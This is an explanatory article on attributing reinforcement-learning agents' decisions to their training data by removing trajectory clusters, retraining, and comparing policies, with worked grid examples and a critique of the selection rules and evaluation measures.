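# Explaining Trained Agents by Retraining Them on Altered Data and Comparing the Results

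## Agents, recorded experience and explanation by training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Such agents play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. They usually store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can read the reason for a particular choice from those weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning aims to explain such choices.

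Most explanations in that field describe the trained agent, such as what it responds to on the screen or what it predicts will happen next. Fewer identify which of the experiences it learned from made it act as it does. Researchers can test whether particular experiences had this effect by removing them from the training data, retraining with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the new agent acts differently.

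### A grid with a goal and lava

A simple grid world is enough to introduce the terms. The agent occupies one square and can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta et al., 2023) uses a grid like this, with a reward of +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.1 for any other move, so each extra move lowers the total reward.

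The agent's square is its *state*, and the move it makes is its *action*. In a video game the agent gets only a picture of the situation, called an *observation*, but on the grid the observation and the state are equivalent. A *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent picks an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the record of every observation, action and reward from the agent's start until it reaches the goal or the lava. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come from a given point. Many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, but the grid example doesn't need this.

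Suppose the agent is on a square A, two squares to the left of the goal, with a free square B in between. Lava lies directly below A and a wall directly above, so moving up gives a reward of −0.1 and leaves the agent on A. The *state value* of A, written V(A), is the return the agent can expect from A if it follows its policy. For an agent that heads straight for the goal, V(A) is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q(A, right) is therefore also 0.9. Q(A, up) is 0.8 because the agent bumps into the wall first, Q(A, left) is 0.7 because it first steps away from the goal, and Q(A, down) is −1 because the lava ends the run. An agent that had these four values would only need to pick the action with the largest one.

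### Learning from a fixed record

The agent does not start with them and has to estimate them from experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it gathers that experience itself by trying actions. In *offline reinforcement learning*, it learns from a dataset that is collected once and stays unaltered during training, and it has no contact with the environment until training has finished (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). This is appealing in healthcare or driving, where trial and error is dangerous.

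The same arrangement makes an agent convenient to experiment on. An offline agent learns entirely from a file of recorded experience, so anyone who has the file can delete part of it, run the same algorithm on the rest and compare the two policies. By contrast, if an agent that gathers its own data loses one early experience, it will behave a little differently and so record different experiences from then on.

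A very small case shows how a recorded event gets into a decision. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a) and corrects one entry after each recorded step. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state the agent lands in, and α is the learning rate, which scales each correction. The term with the maximum is the estimated value of the best action in s′. In this example, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and every entry starts at zero. The algorithm goes through three short recorded trajectories once, in this order: a fall from A into the lava, a run from B to the goal, and a single step from A to B, where the recording stops.

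The fall moves Q(A, down) to −0.5. The run from B moves Q(B, right) to 0.5. When the algorithm comes to the step from A to B, it adds the reward of −0.1 to the 0.5 now standing at B, takes half, and arrives at Q(A, right) = 0.2. No trajectory ever tried up or left at A, so those entries stay at zero, and the agent goes right. Now rerun the whole thing with one trajectory missing:

| Record used | Q(A, right) | Q(A, down) | Choice at A |
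|---|---|---|---|
| All three trajectories | 0.2 | −0.5 | right |
| Without the fall into the lava | 0.2 | 0 | right |
| Without the run from B to the goal | −0.05 | −0.5 | up or left |
| Without the step from A to B | 0 | −0.5 | up, left or right (tied) |

The decision to go right in A depends on the run from B, which never touched A, rather than on the fall into the lava, which happened there. Values travel backwards from the goal one recorded step at a time, so a decision can depend on events some distance away. Deshmukh and colleagues report the same thing on a larger grid. Their agent goes right in cell (1,1), and they trace this choice to three trajectories, only one of which passes through that cell.

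The experiment is the same for real offline algorithms, though they go over the data many times and usually use a neural network instead of the table. They are also less likely to favor an untried action, such as up in the third row, which wins here only because nobody had tried it.

The method also treats the agent as a black box, in that it needs only the agent's actions, which are in the last column of the table, and someone who can train the agent again. It does not need the weights or anything else from inside the agent. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, count it as a main advantage of retraining that it works with any class of model, whereas faster gradient-based estimates need assumptions about the model, some of which are known to fail for deep networks. However, retraining requires the original data, algorithm and settings, which an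 outsider seldom has. Without them, a policy trained to imitate the agent may have to stand in for it.

### Three questions about one decision

Someone who asks why the agent went right at A may be asking any of several different questions, and much of the confusion about explanations comes from answering one of them with a method meant for another.

An explanation may aim to identify which features of the input mattered. For agents that see images, the usual tool is a saliency map, a picture of the scene with the influential regions marked. A common method, described by Saulières, is to blur a small patch of the image, record how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. A map for the game Ms. Pac-Man might mark the character and the pills on the path to her right. A viewer will readily conclude that the agent is going for the pills, but that conclusion may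 be wrong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use such maps and found that the explanations drawn from them were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They then tested such claims by intervening in Atari games, and they advise treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses. Even a faultless map would not explain how the agent came to respond to pills.

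One can also ask what simpler rule would produce the same behaviour. Distillation answers this by training a small, readable model, often a decision tree, to imitate the agent, and then reading that model instead. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), the tree learns from the agent's choices both in situations the agent reaches and in those the tree itself reaches, because an imitator trained only on the expert's runs has no guidance once it strays from them. Opinions differ on how well distillation works. Deshmukh and colleagues dismiss it as failing to approximate complex agents. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, think reasonable fidelity is achievable, but they add that the explanation is of the approximation and not the original policy, an objection that applies however good the tree is.

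The remaining question is which past data led to the decision. An *attribution* answers it by stating that the decision depends on a particular part of the training data. A developer can then inspect that data, such as a run into the lava or a faulty recording, and perhaps correct it. An attribution does not explain the decision in terms of pixels or rules, so Deshmukh and colleagues seem right to present their approach as a complement to saliency.

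*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) calls the retrained policies of Deshmukh and colleagues "surrogate policies", which can be confusing because the term elsewhere in the field means a distilled imitation of the agent. A distilled tree is meant to act as the agent does, whereas a policy retrained without some of the data is informative where it acts differently.

### Leaving one example out

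The experiment is much older than reinforcement learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion in 1982 and used it to study outliers in regression. For example, if most points lie on y = 2x, one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2 can pull a least-squares line so far that it misses nearly every point. Leaving out each point in turn and refitting the line shows which one is responsible.

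Machine learning took over the idea under the name *leave-one-out retraining*. Let D be the training data and z one item in it. Let f(D) be any number one can measure on a model trained on D, such as its error on a test question. The effect of z is then

$$f(D) - f(D \setminus z)$$

where D∖z means the data without z. For the agent on the grid, f could be 1 if the trained agent goes right at A and 0 if it does anything else. The run from B then has an effect of 1 and the fall into the lava an effect of 0. (The order of subtraction varies from author to author. *CUPID* (2025), a work on choosing training data for robots, has it the other way round, so a positive number there means that the measured quantity rises when the item goes.)

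Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call leave-one-out retraining the conceptual gold standard, but it is hard to carry out in practice. A dataset of n items requires n + 1 trainings, one with everything and one for each omission. Training also involves chance, such as in the initial weights and the order of the data, so careful experimenters repeat each run. For *LoRIF* (2026), checking just 50 examples on a small language model, with 50 repetitions of each run, required 2,550 training runs. Much research on data attribution therefore aims to estimate the result without retraining.

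### From single trajectories to groups

Apart from the computation it requires, leaving out one item at a time often reveals no change in the agent's actions. If the record in the grid example contains two identical runs from B to the goal, Q(A, right) is 0.325. Deleting either run lowers it to 0.2, and the agent still goes right, so judging by its actions, neither run matters. Deleting both lowers the value to −0.05, and the agent turns elsewhere. The values show the same pattern, since deleting one run lowers Q(A, right) by 0.125 and deleting both lowers it by 0.375, more than twice as much.

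Recorded experience is full of near-copies like these, because agents in similar situations do similar things. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that deleting one example removes only the information that example alone contributes, since whatever it shares with others remains in them. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the joint effect of a set of related examples generally exceeds the sum of their individual effects. The randomness of training also tends to hide whatever small effect a single deletion has. In an experiment for *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), models retrained without different single examples gave almost the same spread of outputs, and the differences emerged only after very many repetitions. Removing a whole group gives a steadier signal, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

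There are exceptions in *D'BEAST*, for which Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car whose policy, like the one on the grid, is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. For 47 of the car's decisions, they looked for the smallest group of recorded mishaps that would change its choice if they removed the mishaps or, in some cases, only the penalties. For 25 of the 47, a single mishap was enough. A table makes this more likely because each mishap directly alters one entry, and data from similar situations can't compensate when it is removed, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. The 47 decisions were also not a random sample. Each came shortly before a comparison policy, computed without the mishaps or without their penalties, failed at its task, which is where one would expect mishaps to matter.

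In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues applied removal and retraining to offline reinforcement learning, using whole trajectories as the unit of removal. Their belief that this was the first work on data attribution for explaining reinforcement learning was slightly overstated. In 2020, *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, by Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, identified single recorded steps whose removal would change the estimate of how well a policy performs, and tested the method on data that included intensive care records. Milani and colleagues also list a 2018 paper by Dao and colleagues that linked individual decisions to influential moments in training. Deshmukh and colleagues added a way to attribute an agent's actions to trajectories by retraining the agent.

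Ideally, they write, one would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the action in a given state. Their grid dataset held only 60 trajectories, but these form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, and each would need its own training run. So they grouped similar trajectories into ten clusters and trained ten more policies, each on the data minus one cluster. This takes ten runs instead of tens of thousands, but it gives a coarser answer. If the action changes, something in the missing cluster mattered, but the comparison alone can't show which trajectory it was.

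## How explanation policies are trained and used to pick out data

Deshmukh and colleagues attribute an agent's decision to part of its training dataset in five steps. They encode each trajectory as a vector, cluster the vectors, compute a vector for each version of the dataset, train a policy on each version, and compare the policies in the state where the agent made the decision. Their main tests used the grid world, Seaquest (an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and surfaces for oxygen), and HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run).

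### From trajectories to clusters

Two trajectories can differ in length and have no state in common, so comparing them step by step doesn't get very far. A sequence model gets around this. It is a neural network that learns to predict how a sequence continues. The best-known ones work on text, but the same designs work on recorded experience if each observation, action and reward counts as one item, or *token*. A trajectory of T steps then has 3T tokens. For each of them the model outputs a vector e, and the trajectory embedding t is the average of these vectors:

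$$t_j = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(e_{o_k,j} + e_{a_k,j} + e_{r_k,j}\right)$$

Here j indexes the trajectory, k indexes the step, and o, a and r are the observation, action and reward. The averaging comes from language processing, where the mean of a sentence's word vectors represents the whole sentence. For Seaquest and HalfCheetah, Deshmukh and colleagues used transformers that others had already trained on recorded experience. For the grid, they trained their own small LSTM, an older type of sequence model.

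A long game of Seaquest includes surfacing, fighting and dying, and averaging over the whole game would blend all three into one vector. The experimenters therefore cut the Seaquest recordings into pieces of 30 steps and the HalfCheetah recordings into pieces of 25, and treated each piece as a separate trajectory. They chose these lengths partly to fit the transformers' input size and partly because they produced good clusters, so the unit of explanation is to some extent the experimenters' choice. The grid trajectories were short enough to leave whole.

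The next step groups the embeddings using X-means, an extension of the standard clustering algorithm, K-means. In K-means, the user chooses the number of clusters beforehand. The algorithm places that many centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. X-means determines the number of clusters from the data by splitting clusters in two and keeping a split only if it improves a score that penalises extra clusters. It found ten clusters on the grid, eight in Seaquest and ten in HalfCheetah.

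People can often recognise a behaviour in a cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues describe one grid cluster as "falling into lava", one Seaquest cluster as "filling oxygen" and one HalfCheetah cluster as taking long forward strides. They chose these labels after looking at the clusters, and the algorithm does not guarantee that a cluster will have a describable theme.

### One vector for each dataset

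If removing either of two clusters changes the agent's action, the smaller change to the data is the more specific explanation. To compare such changes, the method needs a measure of how far a complementary dataset lies from the full one, and the data embedding provides it. For a set of trajectories, add up the embeddings, divide by a constant M, and apply a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

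$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \bar d_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T_{\text{soft}})}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/T_{\text{soft}})}$$

In the softmax, j and k index the features, which are the entries of the vector. T<sub>soft</sub> is a temperature, and a higher one makes the weights more even. The sum does not depend on the order of the trajectories, which is desirable for a set. M is the same for every version of the dataset, so leaving out a cluster subtracts that cluster's share from s.

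Take a made-up dataset of 20 trajectories in three clusters, with embeddings of only two features, M = 100 and a temperature of 1.

| Data | Sum of embeddings | s | Data embedding | Distance from full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 trajectories | (60, 20) | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.599, 0.401) | |
| Without cluster 1 (10 trajectories) | (29, 9) | (0.29, 0.09) | (0.550, 0.450) | 0.05 |
| Without cluster 2 (8 trajectories) | (40, 16) | (0.40, 0.16) | (0.560, 0.440) | 0.04 |
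| Without cluster 3 (2 trajectories) | (51, 15) | (0.51, 0.15) | (0.589, 0.411) | 0.01 |

The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight must be shifted, and how far, to turn one set of weights into the other. With two features one unit apart, it is the difference between the first entries. In this example the distance rises with the number of trajectories removed, but it doesn't have to, because it also depends on their embeddings. It is therefore a rather unreliable measure of how many trajectories were removed.

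### Training the explanation policies

The fourth step takes nearly all the computing time. For each cluster, Deshmukh and colleagues remove its trajectories and train a new policy on the rest, using the same algorithm, initial weights, optimiser and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as for the original policy. On the grid, the algorithm first learns a model of the environment from the recorded data. For Seaquest and HalfCheetah, they use versions of soft actor-critic, which trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose actions.

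Keeping everything else fixed makes it possible to attribute a difference in behaviour to the data. The control is good but not perfect. Equal initial weights remove one source of randomness, but the algorithm still receives different batches when the dataset is shorter. The Seaquest and HalfCheetah policies were also trained until performance stopped improving, which may take a different number of updates in each run.

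### Choosing a cluster for one decision

All the policies are now ready, and the last step can begin. Let s now be the state in question, π<sub>orig</sub> the original policy and π<sub>j</sub> the explanation policy trained without cluster j. The rule first finds the explanation policies whose action lies farthest from the original action:

$$K(s) = \arg\max_j \; \text{dist}\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s), \pi_j(s)\big)$$

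If several tie for the largest distance, K(s) contains all of them. Among these candidates, the rule then selects the cluster whose removal changed the data embedding least:

$$c(s) = \arg\min_{k \in K(s)} \; W(\bar d_{\text{orig}}, \bar d_k)$$

Suppose the original policy goes right in some state of the made-up example. The policy trained without cluster 1 also goes right, but the policies trained without cluster 2 and without cluster 3 each go up. The action distance is 0 for the same action and 1 for any other, because up is no closer to right than down is. The distances are therefore 0, 1 and 1, which rules out cluster 1 even though it makes up half of the data. Of the remaining two, the rule attributes the decision to cluster 3 because its data distance is 0.01, compared with 0.04 for cluster 2.

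However, removing cluster 2 changed the action just as much. The decision depends on both clusters, in the sense that removing either one changes it, but the rule reports only one. A developer who inspected cluster 3, found nothing wrong and stopped there could overlook a faulty recording in cluster 2. Listing every cluster whose removal changes the action would require no further training, since all the policies already exist.

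A cluster may also contain far more trajectories than anyone wants to look at, so Deshmukh and colleagues show three from the chosen cluster, selected by matching the situation under discussion with the trajectories in the cluster. These three are the ones that look most relevant, but the experiment removes the whole cluster, and no one has retrained the agent with only these three removed. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, extended the method by ranking the trajectories within a cluster.

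### Ties, near-ties and states where nothing changes

The same rule works quite differently depending on the kind of action and on how many policies differ from the original.

With discrete actions, all the policies that depart from the original tie, and the data distance decides between them. In Seaquest this would happen nearly everywhere. Each of the eight explanation policies differs from the original in 90 to 94% of states, so on average more than seven of the eight are candidates at once. The cluster with the smallest data distance, cluster 5, would then win whenever its own policy differs, which is in about 93% of states. What the agent does hardly enters into it. (The published share for cluster 5 is only 31%, so Deshmukh and colleagues may have measured the distance between Seaquest actions in some other way.)

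With continuous actions, the data distance hardly ever matters. A HalfCheetah action is a list of six torques, one for each joint, and two policies practically never lie at exactly the same distance from a third, so the first formula leaves a single candidate. For example, a robot with one joint might be trained on the made-up dataset above. The original policy sets a torque of 0.50, and the policies trained without clusters 1, 2 and 3 set 0.09, 0.48 and 0.10. The squared differences are 0.168, 0.0004 and 0.160, so the rule picks cluster 1, which has ten trajectories, even though removing cluster 3, which has only two, changes the torque almost as much.

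The published results fit this. In HalfCheetah, the cluster with the largest data distance still receives almost 10% of the attributions. On the grid, the cluster with the largest data distance receives none. The cluster with the second largest also receives none, even though the policy trained without it differs from the original in 14% of states, as often as any other.

A tolerance would bring the two cases closer together. A continuous action would count as changed only if it moved by more than a set amount, and the policy with the smallest change to the data would then be chosen from those whose action changed. The tolerance should be set using a control run, since two trainings on identical data can also produce slightly different torques.

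The explanation policies may also all choose the same action as the original policy. All the action distances are then zero, so every cluster ties for the largest and becomes a candidate. The printed algorithm does not check for this case. It goes on to compare data distances and returns the cluster whose removal changed the data least, as if the decision depended on that cluster, even though the agent retrained without it made the same decision.

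On the grid, each of the ten explanation policies differs from the original in between 2% and 14% of states. These rates add up to 82%, so in at least 18% of states none of the ten differs from the original. In those states, the rule as printed would return cluster 6, which has the smallest data distance. Cluster 6 also receives half of all the published grid attributions, and some of those could be defaults of this kind.

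The method can easily fix this by reporting that removing any single cluster leaves the decision unchanged when the largest action distance is zero. This result is also useful, since it may mean that the agent learned the same thing from several clusters, for example from different routes to the same goal. Clustering groups near-copies so that the method can remove them together, but it may separate routes that look different even if the agent learns the same thing from them.

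### The smallest set that changes the action

Deshmukh and colleagues would ideally search for the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the action, and the two formulas are substitutes for that search. The rule for discrete actions follows it closely, but uses clusters instead of arbitrary sets and the data distance instead of counting trajectories. The rule for continuous actions does not follow it closely, as the torque example shows.

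In the worst case, an exact search would have to train a policy for every subset of the data. Sixty trajectories have more than 10<sup>18</sup> subsets, so at one second per training run the search would take about 37 billion years. The 717 Seaquest recordings form over 250,000 pairs even before they are cut into pieces.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. They studied programs that sort short texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Instead of retraining for each example, they estimated how removing it would shift the predicted probability. They then collected examples, largest effect first, until the estimated shifts added up to a changed prediction, and retrained once to check. A refined version recalculated the estimates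 after a provisional removal and looked for a smaller set inside the one already found.

The results depended heavily on the task. With simple word counts as input, the refined version found a set for 78% of the film reviews, and the prediction flipped after retraining in practically all of these cases. For student essays, it found a set only about one time in ten. For tweets represented by a neural network's features, it found one for 90%, but the prediction flipped for only 68%. Refinement also shrank the sets, from 352 essays to 134 on average in one setting. The simple version's sets were therefore often much larger than necessary, and the refined version isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. Yang and colleagues also point out that several distinct sets may each flip the same prediction, in which case no single set can be called the data behind it.

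They used only logistic regression, a simple model for which such estimates work well. The estimates work less well for deep networks, which most policies are. Some methods give every example a fixed score and then take the highest scorers. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies cases in which these methods fail because the effects of examples do not simply add up, a problem that better estimates of single effects would not fix. The two identical runs to the goal in the earlier grid example are such a case, since a score based on the agent's action would be zero for both.

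The search is much easier when the policy is a table. Irfan and colleagues could recompute their simulated car's table exactly from the recorded updates, with any group of mishaps left out, so they could test many groups for each decision. They did not test every combination, because the last stage of training alone contained 75,614 recorded mishaps. They considered only mishaps in the state under discussion and in the states to which the chosen action and its alternative lead, grouped by action and type of event or by training episode. They report the smallest group among these candidates. No smaller group could exist in the 25 cases where a single mishap was enough, but in the others there might be a smaller combination that they did not test, perhaps involving mishaps further along the road.

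Using clusters avoids the search but gives a coarser answer. A developer who needs to know which trajectories in a cluster mattered can split it in half and train two more policies, then split again. If neither half changes the action on its own, the halves probably contain similar information, and the whole cluster is the right answer.

### What the method costs

With n clusters, the method requires n training runs in addition to the original one. Each trajectory is missing from exactly one of the n complementary datasets, so the explanation policies together are trained on n − 1 times as much data as the original agent. With ten clusters, explaining the agent takes about nine times as much training as producing it.

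The extra training was not much of an obstacle in the published experiments. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the policies for Seaquest in parallel on a single graphics processor, and did the same for HalfCheetah. But if training an agent once already strains the available computing resources, nine times as much computation is prohibitive. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, applied the same idea to simulated robots that balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy. They removed 33 clusters across nine settings, which took 42 training runs including an original policy for each setting. To save computing time, they used smaller models than the agent they wanted to explain, but they still describe the analysis as computationally intensive. The drawback of this approach is that a smaller model may depend on its data differently from the large one.

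The explanation policies need to be trained just once, however many decisions they are used to explain. Explaining another decision only requires running each policy on one more state, whereas a search for the smallest set, like the one Yang and colleagues use, has to start again for every decision.

More clusters would give more specific answers, but each one adds a training run, and removing a smaller cluster has a smaller effect, which is harder to tell from chance. With 60 clusters of one trajectory each, the grid experiment would be the same as leave-one-out retraining. Repeating the runs to average out chance multiplies their number. Training the original policy and ten explanation policies five times each takes 55 runs.

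### Other ways to form the groups

An attribution can only identify one of the groups formed beforehand, so the choice of groups matters as much as the selection rule. Researchers have formed these groups in several ways.

Rajapakse and colleagues follow the original method closely. They cut recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, embed them with the agent's own transformer, and cluster them with K-means. They choose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They acknowledge that the outcome is sensitive to both the encoding and the clustering. In a plot for a simulated four-legged robot, one cluster consists of two or more separate clumps, so it may well combine different behaviours. They describe each cluster by the pieces nearest its centre, which in a case like this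 may represent only one of the clumps, or none.

Pieces of fixed length can also start in the middle of one behaviour and end in the middle of the next. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, let the boundaries fall wherever the behaviour changes. Their network assigns one of a limited set of codes to each moment of a recording, 16 codes for a small grid and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. They then connect the codes in a graph, according to how often one follows another and how similar they are, and cut the graph into parts that have few connections between them. A property of the graph, the largest gap between its eigenvalues, determines the number of parts. (In the formula as printed, the connection gets stronger the further apart two codes are. That is the opposite of the stated intention, so a minus sign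 is probably missing.)

This yields ten behaviours in Seaquest, such as moving left, moving right and filling oxygen. Several groups in Seaquest and on the small grid are labelled only as some kind of exploration. One setting had to be tuned until the groups made sense to people.

Rishav and colleagues also attribute decisions without leaving groups out. They train a separate model on each group alone to imitate the actions in it, then attribute the agent's action to the group whose imitator comes closest to it. This takes less computation, because the imitators together go through the data only once, but it finds the recorded behaviour that the action resembles, which need not be the data on which the action depends. For example, an agent may steer away from lava because its data contain falls into lava. An imitator trained on those falls heads for the lava, so its action will not match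 the agent's, and the method will attribute the decision to another group. Retraining without the falls could reveal the dependence.

One could also group trajectories by source. Offline datasets often mix recordings from several policies, for instance from a skilled agent and a half-trained one, or from several human drivers. If the groups followed these sources, an attribution would link a decision to what a particular driver did, and a developer could act on that directly. Clustering is unnecessary if the dataset labels its sources, but otherwise one has to infer them.

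Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose two methods for this, mainly with a view to organising data for training. The one closer to K-means has policies in place of centres. It starts with random groups, trains a policy to imitate each group, moves every trajectory to the policy most likely to have produced its actions, and repeats until no trajectory moves. If the indicator w<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when trajectory i belongs to group j and 0 otherwise, the method looks for the groups and policies that maximise

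$$\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij} \sum_{h} \log P(a_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h}, \theta_j)$$

where θ<sub>j</sub> stands for the parameters of policy j, and h runs over the steps. The other method encodes each trajectory as a vector and, during training, pulls the vectors towards a set of learned centres.

On a HalfCheetah dataset that mixes recordings from a medium and an expert policy, both methods recovered the sources almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Sorting the trajectories by total reward alone scored 0.97, so this was an easy case. However, a plain embedding followed by K-means scored 0.00 there and no more than 0.10 on any of the eight datasets. Most trajectory clustering for explanations uses broadly the same method with a different encoder. The result shows that such clusters need not correspond to the policies that produced the data, so they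 should not be interpreted that way without checking.

The two new methods also failed in some cases. In a grid world with two special squares, one expert always visits them, one never does, and one ignores them. The last two experts often take nearly identical routes, and the methods scored only 0.02 and 0.43.

Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. If policies always take the same action in the same state, we can tell that two trajectories came from different policies only when they take different actions in the same state. Suppose one trajectory goes left in a certain state, another goes right in that state, and a third never visits it. The first two must come from different policies, but the third could belong with either. Hu and colleagues prove that finding a consistent grouping is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and that several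 groupings can be equally valid. If the third trajectory is the one that taught the agent its action, the decision will be attributed to whichever group that trajectory was placed in.

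## Measuring how far policies and datasets differ

Deshmukh and colleagues use three measures to compare each explanation policy with the original. The initial state value estimates how much reward a policy will collect from the start of a run. Action contrast records how often, or by how much, its actions differ from the original's, and the action-value difference estimates how much reward those changes lose. Their attribution rule uses only the distance between actions and the Wasserstein distance between data embeddings. They use the other measures to check whether the results make sense.

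Deshmukh and colleagues published averages for every cluster in their three main experiments, on the grid, in Seaquest and in HalfCheetah (where the dataset held 1,000 trajectories), and in two additional experiments. One of the additional experiments trained the Seaquest agent with a different algorithm, and the other used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. They did not report the correlations and counts of decisions below, which are calculated from those averages.

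### Initial state value

The formula comes from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020):

$$\hat V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim D}\big[\,Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))\,\big]$$

The initial state value is the average estimated action value Q over the starting states in the dataset D, with the policy π choosing the action in each state. The estimates come from the *critic*, the network that learns action values during training. Because the initial state value is computed without running the policy, it is a prediction of the policy's return and may be wrong.

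In the 2020 work, the estimate only helps to draw up a shortlist. A developer trains many policies with different settings, ranks them by estimated value, and then runs the best few in the real environment, where a bad estimate would come to light. Deshmukh and colleagues report the estimates without that last step, although all their environments are simulations in which they could have measured the returns. (Rajapakse and colleagues later used scores that compare returns on each of several objectives.)

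The distinction matters because removing data can raise the estimated return while lowering the real one. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in four moves, for a return of −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, avoiding a two-move shortcut that starts with a lava square. If we delete every recorded fall into the lava, a critic that generalises from ordinary squares may value the shortcut at −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. The retrained policy would then take the shortcut and get −1, so its initial state value would rise by 0.2 while its real return would fall by 1.7.

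The main Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments were based on soft actor-critic, which has little protection against this kind of error. It is meant for agents that keep gathering data and so find out when an action is worse than expected. The two additional experiments used batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions that are reasonably common in the recorded data.

Refitting the critic could also help. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) distinguishes between reusing the critic from training and fitting a new one to the finished policy, known as fitted Q-evaluation. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) don't specify which they did. A reused critic was trained only on the complementary dataset, whereas one refitted on the full data would also have learned from the lava, and every policy would be judged on the same data. Zhang and Jiang found in *Towards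 Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that poor critics made it harder to choose between policies in tasks with continuous actions, like HalfCheetah, so they added a separate evaluation of the policies.

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's value "matches or exceeds" those of the explanation policies in all three main experiments. They conclude that it outperforms policies trained without important behaviours. The published values are as follows:

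| Experiment | Original | Lowest explanation policy | Explanation policies above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.3061 | 0.2857 (without cluster 3) | none |
| Seaquest | 86.0 | 3.0 (without cluster 3) | 87.3 (without 5), 89.2 (without 7) |
| HalfCheetah | 131.5 | 83.6 (without cluster 9) | 133.5 (without 3), 138.8 (without 5), 135.7 (without 7) |
| Seaquest, BCQ | 1.39 | 0.60 (without cluster 1) | none |
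| Breakout, BCQ | 1.457 | 1.172 (without cluster 6) | 1.506 (without 1), 1.468 (without 5) |

Of the three main experiments, the statement is true only of the grid. The excesses in the other two are small, at most 5.5%, and could be due to chance or to an overoptimistic critic. Some recordings may also have harmed the agent more than they helped it, in which case the higher value would be a real and useful finding. The estimates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

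Even on the grid, most of the gaps are too small to mean much. Each extra move lowers the return by 0.1, so if one of the 60 recorded starts led to a route one move longer, the average would fall by about 0.0017 (ignoring any discount). Eight of the ten explanation policies are within 0.0015 of the original, so their lower values probably reflect small estimation errors more than longer routes. Only the other two, trained without cluster 3 and cluster 4 respectively, fall clearly below the original.

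The two Seaquest experiments used the same recordings, yet the original policy's initial state value is 86.0 in one and 1.39 in the other. Neither number is a game score, and each can only be compared with numbers from the same experiment.

### Action contrast

For discrete actions, action contrast is the share of states in which the explanation policy picks a different action. For continuous actions, it is the average squared difference:

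$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s) \neq \pi_j(s))\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s) - \pi_j(s))^2\big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the most direct measure because it needs no critic. On the grid, all the published contrasts are close to multiples of 1/49, so Deshmukh and colleagues probably compared the actions on 49 squares. Leaving out cluster 2, 4 or 9 changes the action on seven of them, while leaving out cluster 7 or 8 changes it on one.

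An average over states depends on which states are included. Deshmukh and colleagues don't describe how they chose the states for environments other than the grid. Suppose a simulated car meets a pedestrian in one state out of a hundred. A retrained policy that no longer brakes for pedestrians, but otherwise drives as before, has an action contrast of 0.01. If the test states come only from motorway driving with no pedestrians, its action contrast is zero.

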